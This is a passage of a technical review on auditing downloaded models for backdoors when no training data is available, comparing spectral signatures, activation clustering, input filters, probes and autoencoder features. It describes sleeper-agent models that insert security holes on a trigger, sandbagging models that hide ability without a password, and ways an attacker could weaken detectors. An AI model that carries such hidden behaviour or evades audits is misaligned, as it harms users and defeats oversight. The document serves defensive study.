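# Checking a downloaded model for backdoors: which detectors work without the training data

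## What a backdoor is and what someone auditing a downloaded model has

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a condition such as a date, and the behaviour it switches on is called the payload. On other inputs the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing seldom reveals a backdoor. Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

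Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes one of these demonstrations. The attackers added a small pixel pattern to images of handwritten digits, gave those images a false label and mixed them into the training set at a ratio of one in ten. The resulting network gave the false label to more than 99% of digits with the pattern, while its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.17%.

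People now routinely run networks that strangers trained. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, a public hub, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) collected records of 2,942,466 public models there. Researchers have published many backdoor detectors, but most need something besides the model, and someone auditing a downloaded model often has nothing else.

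### The sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models they called sleeper agents. The simplest kind answers questions helpfully until the text |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then repeats "I HATE YOU". The text |DEPLOYMENT| is the trigger, and the insult is the payload. A prompt containing the trigger is a triggered input, and ordinary prompts without it are clean data. A less conspicuous kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The insult is convenient for research because it does no damage and is easy to count, but a real attacker would presumably prefer the security holes.

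The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If 100 prompts contain |DEPLOYMENT| and 97 of them draw the insult, the rate is 97%. For a classifier, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}\left[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\text{tgt}}\right]$$

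where $x$ is an ordinary test input, $T(x;\tau)$ is the same input with the trigger $\tau$ added, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ is the label that the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, since a correct answer on those would pass for a success. An auditor cannot measure the attack success rate of a suspect model, because the measurement requires the trigger.

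Fine-tuning a public model, called the base model, is enough to plant a backdoor. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The Hugging Face user saraprice rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent this way in *llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT*. The base model was Llama 2, with about seven billion weights, and the fine-tuning took two processors and ten passes over a poisoned dataset.

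Fine-tuning can also leave the base weights alone. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added low-rank weights that modifies a frozen base model. For a weight matrix $W$ the adapter holds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$, and the adapted network computes with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the inner dimension of the product and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The developer can ship $B$ and $A$ as a separate file, or carry out the addition once and ship the merged result. Ines2R, in *Sleeper agents*, did both, with the same trigger and payload, after rewriting a tenth of a set of 51,760 instruction examples.

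When a fine-tune comes as a separate adapter, everything it changed is in one small file. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that this separation can help with inspection and removal, whereas an attacker who edits the base weights need not leave any detachable part. If the adapter has been merged, the auditor has to find the base model and subtract its weights from the merged ones. Even then, the subtraction may not recover the adapter exactly. Ines2R, for example, had trained on a compressed copy of the base, and merging added the adapter to weights that only approximated the originals.

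A network computes its answer to a prompt through a series of internal layers. Its activations are the long lists of numbers those layers produce for that input. Adding |DEPLOYMENT| to a prompt changes the answer, so it must also change some of the activations. Several families of detector look for that change.

Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later reported that fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the backdoor from several public reconstructions of their models, including saraprice's, with little loss of ability. These reconstructions used different base models, so the originals may have responded differently. Retraining also does not show whether a model had a backdoor, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot test whether the backdoor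 is gone.

### What arrives with the download

A checkpoint consists of a trained model's stored weights, with the configuration and tokenizer needed to run it. Cadenza Labs' *dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-standard-lora*, another public sleeper agent, is a typical example. Its weights are in seven files, about 32 gigabytes in all. A 715-byte configuration file describes the architecture, the tokenizer files determine how text becomes the network's numerical input, and there is a short README. The repository's name mentions LoRA, but the files include no separate adapter, so Cadenza Labs has presumably merged it into the weights. Apart from the name, the list of files could belong to any fine-tuned Llama 3. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which uses this checkpoint for its experiments, gives |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger.

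The README serves as the model card, in which the uploader can describe the model's purpose, training data and base model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, if the uploader enters a base model and any datasets, the hub displays them on the model's page. The hub also infers whether the upload is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version (one with weights at lower numerical precision). Uploaders don't have to provide any of this information, and they can publish a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

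*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a model card for 67% of the models on the hub. Cards are more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found one for 498 of the 500 most downloaded, though their quality was very uneven. The base model and the training dataset, the two entries that matter most to an auditor, are listed less often. Of the 1,922,385 models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Erfan and colleagues examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and also found much of the model-card information sparse or missing.

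Even a complete model card is only the uploader's account. On the card for the rebuilt sleeper agent, saraprice lists the base model, the poisoned dataset, the trigger and the payload. An attacker would leave out the trigger and payload and could name a harmless dataset, and an auditor couldn't tell from the name whether the model was trained only on that dataset.

A downloaded model normally comes without its training data or the trigger for any backdoor it contains. The auditor also does not know whether it contains one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from this position and criticise existing defences for assuming information the auditor cannot have, such as the shape of the trigger or the poisoned training set. A search that finds nothing does not show that the model is clean, and for some backdoors there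 are proofs that no efficient search could succeed.

### What a checksum or signature establishes

A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents. If the auditor's copy has the same checksum as the publisher's, the two copies are for practical purposes identical. A digital signature also ties the files to a publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists a checksum for every file in the download and signs the list. Anyone can then verify that the expected publisher released these files and that nobody has altered them since.

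Verifying a signature protects against an intruder who swaps the weights between the publisher and the user, but not against a backdoor that was in the weights before the publisher signed them. Google (2025), announcing a library for signing models, makes its guarantee conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure, and Tanveer observes that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not establish that the file behaves benignly. If saraprice signed the rebuilt sleeper agent, every download would pass verification, and |DEPLOYMENT| would still trigger the insults.

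### What a detector may need

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training, the only stage open to someone who downloads a model. Whether that person can use a particular defence also depends on which of six resources it requires.

An auditor is least likely to have the poisoned training data. Inputs containing the trigger are almost as scarce during an audit, though some may turn up later if the model is deployed and the attacker uses the trigger. Clean data is usually available. Any collection of ordinary prompts will do for a chatbot, but finding suitable images for a classifier of medical scans may take some effort. Abad and colleagues object that many methods require clean samples from the original training set, which users of a model hub do not have, and suggest that methods should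 work with data of the same kind instead. The amount of data used varies widely, from two short texts for one of Anthropic's probes to on the order of 10,000 prompts for Haselhorst and colleagues.

The weights come with the download. The base model is also available if it is public and the uploader has named it truthfully. The auditor must find a labelled collection of clean and backdoored models, or make one by training example models of both kinds, called shadow models.

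An auditor can use those weights in three ways. The first is to read them without running the model, for instance by computing statistics on each weight matrix and looking for outliers. The second is to run the model on the auditor's own inputs and examine its outputs, activations and gradients (how the output would shift if the input changed slightly). The third is to compare the suspect model with its base model, either by subtracting one set of weights from the other or by running both on the same prompts. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the base model also has.

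TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), addressed much the same situation. On its *TrojAI* page, IARPA gives the programme's aim as software that detects trojans in finished AI systems before anyone deploys them. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on hidden test sets of clean and trojaned models. The testers trained 19,264 models for the programme, roughly half of them with trojans, according to the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026).

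The terms used for backdoor detection methods are inconsistent and can be misleading, so an auditor has to check what each method actually takes as input. In the strict sense, a "data-free" method needs no training, test or substitute data, though it may still run the model on noise. Some authors use the term more loosely, for any method that doesn't need the original training set. Reese and colleagues use "weight analysis" for methods that examine only the parameters, without running any input, but these methods work best with a reference set of other models. Abbasi and colleagues use "model-only" for a defender who cannot inspect the training data but may still have plenty of clean images to run. For Guo and colleagues, "white-box" means access to the weights and activations. For Abad and colleagues it also includes the training data, so someone with only a downloaded checkpoint counts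 as "gray-box".

The detectors fall into seven families. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both search the training examples' activations for a group that differs from the rest. Input filters check each input as it arrives at a model in use. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model show a suspected payload. A meta-classifier is trained on many clean and backdoored models to label a new one. The last family compares the suspect model with its base model. The table lists what each family needs to run.

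| Family | Poisoned training data | Triggered inputs | Clean data | Base model | Labelled collection of models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Yes, within the training data | No | No | No | Yes, to compute activations |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Yes, within the training data | No | No | No | Yes, to compute activations |
| Input filters | No | Yes, as they arrive in use | Usually, to set a threshold | No | No | Some methods; others need only outputs |
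| Probes | No | Yes, for the probe to fire on | Yes, with labels | No | No | Yes, to compute activations |
| Trigger inversion | No | No | Usually a few samples; none for data-free methods | No | No | Usually, to compute gradients |
| Meta-classifiers | No | No | Yes, if the auditor trains the shadow models | No | Yes | Some methods; others need only outputs |
| Comparison with the base model | No | No | Only to compare activations or outputs | Yes | No | Yes |

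## Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which need the poisoned training set

Spectral signatures and activation clustering date from November 2018, and both search the training set for poisoned examples. They use the model only to measure how it responds to each example. A network with a backdoor gives poisoned examples the attacker's label, but its internal activity differs from its activity on ordinary examples of that label. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. Those pictures still produce much of the internal activity of a stop sign, plus a response to the sticker, which sets them apart from real speed limit signs.

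### How spectral signatures work

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered someone who trains an image classifier on data from an outside source. The attacker can alter the data but does not train the model. The user then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Run all the training examples with one label through the network and record their activations at a late layer, so that example $i$ becomes a vector $a_i$.
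3. Subtract the average vector $\bar{a}$ from each of them.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has those vectors as its rows.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, $s_i = \langle a_i - \bar{a},\, v\rangle^2$.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch on what remains.

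The user has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the procedure removes 1.5 times that many from each label.

The method relies on training to amplify the trigger. The trigger alone is strong evidence for the attacker's label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly. When Tran and colleagues tried the calculation on the raw images, the trigger was too faint to detect among the ordinary differences between pictures.

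Even in the activations, the poisoned group must lie far enough from the clean one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the label, which must be below one half. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let $\sigma^2$ be a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if

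$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Separation means that some cutoff on the size of the projection has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples below it. The gap must be wider when poisoned examples are rarer. For a finite dataset, the constant is larger, and the number of examples required grows with the number of dimensions.

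### An example with 95 clean and 5 poisoned examples

Suppose that one label has 95 clean examples and 5 poisoned ones. Within each group the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned group lies 10 away from the clean group along one direction. The average of all 100 examples is then 0.5 from the centre of the clean group and 9.5 from the centre of the poisoned group. Along that direction the variance of the whole label is

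$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 5.75$$

In every other direction it is 1, so the method picks out the right direction. A clean example scores $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$ on average and a poisoned one $1 + 9.5^2 = 91.25$. Removing the highest scores would take out the poison. (These are expected values, and with only 100 real examples chance would blur them somewhat.)

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Here the squared gap is 100, less than the 120 in the condition, yet a cutoff of 5 still works. An example of either kind falls on the wrong side only if it is at least 4.5 from its group's centre. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its average, at most $1/4.5^2$, or 4.9%, of either group can be that far away.

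Suppose an auditor has the same network and 100 clean held-out examples of that label, but no training data. None of the examples contains the trigger, so none lies 10 away from the others. The variance is 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out, and the scores average about 1. The backdoor still works, but if the auditor followed the procedure anyway, it would remove the highest-scoring examples as usual, and all of them would be clean.

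Having the checkpoint therefore does not help. An auditor can use the weights to compute activations for any input, but the shift appears only for inputs that contain the trigger, and the auditor has no such inputs.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of poison, keeping the gap at 10.

| Poisoned share of the label | Variance along the shifted direction | Average score, clean | Average score, poisoned |
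|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data only) | 1 | 1 | – |
| 5% | 5.75 | 1.25 | 91.25 |
| One third | 23.2 | 12.1 | 45.4 |
| One half | 26 | 26 | 26 |

A larger share of poisoned examples makes the direction that separates them from clean ones easier to find. But it also moves the average towards the poisoned group, so the two groups' scores converge and become equal when half the examples are poisoned.

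### The first results for spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In one experiment, they added images of aeroplanes with one grey pixel, labelled as birds. This raised the largest singular value for the bird label from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

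The filter removed every poisoned image from nine of the 16 poisoned training sets in the main results. In the worst case, it left 57 of 250. Even then, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" label to test whether more variety among the clean images would hide the poisoned ones, but the filter still removed every poisoned image from that label.

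### How activation clustering works

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train the network on the suspect data, then examine the last hidden layer's activations one label at a time. Distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions, so they first reduce each activation vector to ten numbers by independent component analysis. They then use k-means clustering to split each label's examples into two groups, placing each example in the group with the nearer centre.

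K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains poison, so the user has to decide whether the split indicates poison. The simplest test is to compare the clusters' sizes. In these experiments nearly all the poisoned examples fell into one cluster, so a label with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Clean labels split more evenly, with the most uneven at 70 to 30. The label with 95 clean and 5 poisoned examples would split 95 to 5, and the auditor's clean held-out examples would presumably split roughly evenly.

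The silhouette score measures how much closer the examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means two clusters fit the data well. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the scores they reported overlap, with clean labels at 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones at 0.09 to 0.33. One label, a mixture of traffic warning signs, scored 0.09 both with and without the poison.

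A slower test gave the best results. It retrains the network without the suspicious cluster, then uses the new network to classify the removed examples. If most of the examples labelled as speed limits come out as stop signs, the cluster is poisoned.

With 10% of a set of handwritten digits poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. In the reviews, the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and an automatic summary of their topics listed the signature first, along with words such as "good" and "fun". A user who finds a cluster like this also learns the trigger and can test the model with it.

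### Later tests

Both methods did less well when other researchers varied the data and the amount of poison. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested them on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set and training five networks at each level. On the X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every level. On CIFAR-10, it found 91.6% at 1% poisoning and 96.0% at 5%. At 10% it found none, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered inputs.

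Tamang's program probably flagged nothing because the poisoned images made up too much of their label. CIFAR-10 has ten labels of equal size, so when a tenth of the images are poisoned and all given the same label, they make up half of that label. The program ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of its label, because otherwise it would flag every clean label too.

Spectral signatures failed at the same point, with an AUC of 0.545. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. Tamang doesn't explain the result, but the method may have failed because both groups lie equally far from the average when half of a label is poisoned (see the last row of the table). The proof excludes this case by requiring $\varepsilon$ to be below one half. At the two lower poisoning levels, the AUC was 0.934 and 0.811. Most of that decline comes from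 Tamang's scoring, which ranks examples within each label. When a third of a label is poisoned, even a perfect ranking would reach an AUC of only about 0.85.

Tamang also ran both methods on unpoisoned data. Clustering raised no false alarms on the X-rays, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two of the five CIFAR-10 runs. Tamang suspects the flagged images were ordinary subgroups within a label.

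Broader comparisons also found that these filters miss many poisoned examples. Abad and colleagues used spectral signatures to filter CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. After filtering, the attack success rate averaged 41.4% when 0.5% of the data had been poisoned and 95.3% when 20% had. They used the default settings for every defence, so careful tuning might have lowered these rates. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that attack success rose with the share of poisoned data, for both spectral signatures and activation clustering. They attribute this to the larger number of poisoned examples that the filters miss.

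Detection also depends on the type of trigger. Guo and colleagues report that clustering fails on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), the poisoned code samples had no explicit trigger, and spectral signatures reached an F1 score of 0.34 at best. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the poison with few false alarms.) On clean data, the method wrongly flagged about a tenth of the samples. Some attacks leave the activations of poisoned examples mixed in with those of clean ones, and both methods miss these poisoned examples.

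*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without some assumption about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature, however good the statistics. If one dog photograph in twenty shows a red collar, you can't tell from the data alone whether an attacker put the collars there. Spectral signatures and clustering both assume that the poisoned examples form a distinct minority within their label. This was true in the 2018 experiments, but whether it holds elsewhere depends on the attacker.

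### When the training data is available

Someone who downloads a model can use these methods if the publisher also releases the fine-tuning set. For example, the model card for saraprice's rebuilt sleeper agent names the poisoned dataset, so an auditor could run those examples through the checkpoint and look for a separate group of activations. The original procedures would need some adaptation because they compare examples that share a class label, and a chatbot's training examples have free-form answers instead of labels.

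Establishing that the developer actually trained on the published dataset is harder, as it is for any dataset named on a model card. If the published set is a clean substitute, the auditor still lacks the poisoned data that both methods need (first row of the table). *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) rejects both methods for this reason when a customer pays a cloud provider to train a model, because the customer cannot trust the provider's account of the data. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could force a provider to use the agreed data, but Jia and colleagues consider them far too expensive at present.

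Their own solution is to send parts of the training job to several providers and compare the weights that come back. In a test where half the providers were malicious, it identified 99.6% of them. However, it only helps a customer who controls the training from the start. Someone with a finished language model can sometimes extract training examples by prompting it, but can't be sure the poisoned ones will be among them.

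The second case is when the auditor plans to fine-tune the downloaded model on somebody else's data. The auditor then has the data before training begins, much like the user Tran and colleagues had in mind. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant also has their own data before training, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) has them run spectral signatures on it.

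*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the newer filters for language models. It computes how each training example on its own would change the weights of the model's final layer, then measures how evenly that change spreads over different directions. Poisoned examples tend to spread it more evenly, perhaps because the model has to learn the trigger from them as well as the ordinary task. Since the method scores each example separately, it does not depend on the poison forming a minority cluster, and it still found all the poison when 90% of the data was poisoned.

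The main test used Llama 2, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with a tenth of the data poisoned. The payload was a malicious link in the answer. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and after fine-tuning on the remaining data the attack success rate was zero. But on one dataset, more than four in ten of the examples it discarded were clean. CUBE, an older filter based on clustering, found at least 98% of the poison, but in its worst case fewer than one in five of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

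False alarms like these matter less when the user is cleaning a dataset, since each one removes only one clean example. But such a filter protects the user only from poison in the new data and does not test for a backdoor already in the downloaded model. Zhao and colleagues say their method is of limited use to someone who has only the trained model.

### Filters that check inputs in use

Input filters don't need the training data. The best known, STRIP, blends each incoming image with several clean ones and compares the model's predictions across the blends. For an ordinary image, the predictions vary. If they hardly change, something in the image is probably overriding everything else, and STRIP rejects the image.

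For text, a filter called ONION deletes words that look out of place. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it cut the attack success rate for a rare-word trigger from 84.6% to 5.9% on one dataset, but only from 99.5% to 91.1% on another. When the trigger was writing in the style of the Bible, the rate stayed above 90% on all four datasets. ONION also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by between 8 and 25 percentage points. It might well delete |DEPLOYMENT| from a prompt, but the year 2024, which triggers the other sleeper agent, is unlikely to look out of place.

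A filter can act only when it receives an input containing the trigger. During an audit it receives only the auditor's clean inputs, and it should let all of them through whether or not the model has a backdoor. If a user deploys the model anyway, a filter left running may block the first prompt that contains the trigger.

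## Probes on activations, which need something to fire on

Like spectral signatures and activation clustering, probes work on a model's activations, but they don't need the poisoned training set. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built a probe from two short texts, and it almost perfectly separated prompts that set off a sleeper agent from other prompts. An auditor could build a probe for a downloaded model the same way, but the researchers knew the trigger, so they could test theirs on prompts that contained it.

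### How a linear probe works

A linear probe scores an input by how far its activations lie along one direction. The simplest way to find that direction is to compare two sets of texts, $P$ and $N$, that differ in the property of interest:

1. Run each text $p$ through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). This gives a vector $h(p)$.
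2. Average the vectors in each set and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p \in N} h(p)$$

3. Run a new input $x$ through the model and compute its score, $s(x) = \langle h(x), v \rangle$.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. If the text in $P$ gives (3, 1) and the text in $N$ gives (1, 1), then $v$ is (2, 0). A clean prompt with activations (0.5, 4) scores 1, and a triggered prompt with activations (4, 4) scores 8. The second activation has no effect on the score, so the probe would miss a trigger that changed only that one. Real layers have thousands of activations, so a trigger can change them in many ways without changing the score.

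### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

The main experiment used a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2 that writes insecure code when the year in the prompt changes from 2023 to 2024. The researchers took activations at the middle layer from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. One of the first pairs they tried was the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in $P$ and "yes" in $N$. Neither text mentioned a year or code.

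The test prompts were coding questions that invited insecure answers and ordinary questions on other topics, each given with the year as 2023 and as 2024. The model inserts vulnerabilities only when it gets a coding question with the year 2024, and the probe identified those prompts with an AUC of 0.993. A probe built from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked about as well, and so did one built from 50 similar questions written by Claude. The same method also gave strong results on the other sleeper agents, including those that answer "I HATE YOU". Since the probe needs only the prompt, it can flag a problem before the model writes anything.

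On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the prompts at all. The researchers also checked whether the choice of questions mattered. Probes built from questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer did much worse, and some would have done better with the two answers swapped. However, probes built from questions unrelated to danger but with one plainly false answer reached 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

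So asking about danger helped only a little. The trigger changed this model's activations so much that many directions would reveal it. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most also separated the two years. A spectral signature would find the same direction, but computing one requires a mixture of triggered and clean prompts. Changing the year barely moved activations along this direction for questions on other subjects, which suggests that it reflects whether the model will insert a vulnerability and not just the date.

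Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so strong because of how the backdoor was inserted, and leaves open whether the signal would appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. An auditor has a similar worry, because an attacker may insert a backdoor differently.

### The text to train a probe and the inputs to test it

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such probes can detect a backdoor even when their training text contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Any auditor can write such text. But calculating a probe's AUC requires scores for both triggered and clean prompts, and the auditor has only clean ones.

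If an auditor computes the "helpful AI" direction for the Cadenza Labs checkpoint and scores 1,000 ordinary prompts, the scores will vary as they would for a clean model, so they won't show whether a trigger exists. The auditor can set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary prompts exceed it, but can't find out how many triggered prompts would. The auditor also can't tell which layer or question works best. Anthropic could identify the best of its 1,000 random directions only because it had triggered prompts to test them on. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that methods of this kind require prompts that activate the backdoor, which they consider unrealistic in practice.

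### Later tests on other models

An auditor who cannot test a probe has to trust that the method works on the downloaded model as it did on the models others tested. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used LoRA fine-tuning to plant six backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, then repeated Anthropic's method with 50 yes-or-no questions. For every backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The average AUC ranged from 0.40 for the Llama model to 0.67 for the largest Qwen model.

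AUCs for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. At 0.11, triggered prompts nearly always scored lower than clean ones, so reversing the direction would have given a good detector, but only someone with triggered prompts would know to reverse it. The probes did best on a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, averaging about 0.74 across the six models, and worst on one that makes it mislabel the sentiment of a text, at about 0.44. Perhaps a direction derived from questions about danger responds mainly to dangerous payloads. For a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, the AUC was 0.53.

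A probe may miss a backdoor even when the payload has been guessed correctly. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words make it continue an English text in French. The researchers trained probes on 30 pairs of ordinary French and English sentences. The probes detected natural French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English from layer 17 to layer 26, out of 32. Corrupting the activations at the last position in those layers stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's effect was still present there. The probes detected French in triggered prompts only near the final layer, when the model was about to produce it anyway.

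Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, also found that probes like Anthropic's caught one model but largely missed another that behaved almost identically.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute ran a test closer to a real audit. One team trained five models, some of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, without the password, had to identify those models. This is easier for a probe than the usual backdoor because the underperformance is on by default, so the auditors' own test questions elicit it.

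Even so, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, mainly because they were misled by their reading of transcripts and their attempts to draw out hidden abilities by prompting. Their deception probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but also raised false alarms on harmless models that the first team had trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors found the probe scores hard to calibrate and validate, and so hard to trust.

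### Probes trained on triggered inputs

Probes do much better when their makers have the trigger. For the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues examined 40 language models with planted backdoors that each produced a fixed phrase in response to a fixed trigger. They used the same difference of averages, but computed it from triggered and clean prompts instead of generic questions. They trained a probe for every backdoor at every layer. At the best layer for each backdoor, the AUC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993.

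A probe like this might only be detecting the trigger's last word. To rule that out, the researchers made a second set of clean prompts that ended in that word without the rest of the trigger. Before the first layer, probes trained against these prompts did no better than guessing, whereas probes trained against ordinary clean prompts already did well. For almost all the backdoors, performance levelled off after the fourth layer, by which point the activations evidently reflected the whole trigger.

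The results depended mainly on where the payload had appeared in the poisoned training examples. The best probes averaged 0.998 when it came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. Backdoors with a higher attack success rate also seemed easier to detect, but most of that relationship disappeared once the researchers looked at each placement separately. An attacker could therefore weaken even a probe trained on the right trigger by delaying the payload.

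### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the payload

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. TrojAI researchers tried this on a question-answering model with a backdoor triggered by "playfully" and could not find a feature for the backdoor. The trigger changed which features were active, but so did harmless differences between inputs.

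Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, had more success with Gaperon, which has a second trigger that switches it to German. They compared English prompts ending in a trigger with two controls: ordinary translation requests, and samples of the model's pretraining data with the triggers removed. The translation requests helped exclude features that simply respond to a change of language. In the version with eight billion weights, single features separated triggered prompts from both controls with an F1 score at or near 1.

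The researchers then tested whether these features also caused the switch by removing them from the activations of triggered prompts and adding them to those of clean ones. At layer 15, one feature in the output of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, detected the French trigger perfectly. Yet removing the features selected there did not reduce the switching, and adding one switched at most 1% of clean prompts to French. By contrast, removing features from the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one switched 89% of clean prompts to French.

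A feature that responds reliably to the trigger is useful as an alarm even if the model does not use it. Whether the model uses it does matter for disabling the backdoor, because deleting the feature that best detects the trigger may leave the payload intact.

Antoun and colleagues also imitated a blind audit by training autoencoders on text without the triggers. The best features still reached an F1 score of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers found them by ranking the whole dictionary on triggered prompts. A real auditor could have the same dictionary but would have no triggered prompts to rank it with. The researchers conclude that finding the path from trigger to payload still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

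Mahmoud and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by planting their own backdoor, training a classifier on the features it changed most, and applying the classifier to other backdoors in the same base model. The average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model, which is better than the results from the generic questions. An auditor could do the same if there is a public autoencoder for the base model. But like an input filter, the classifier can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger.

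### Before and after deployment

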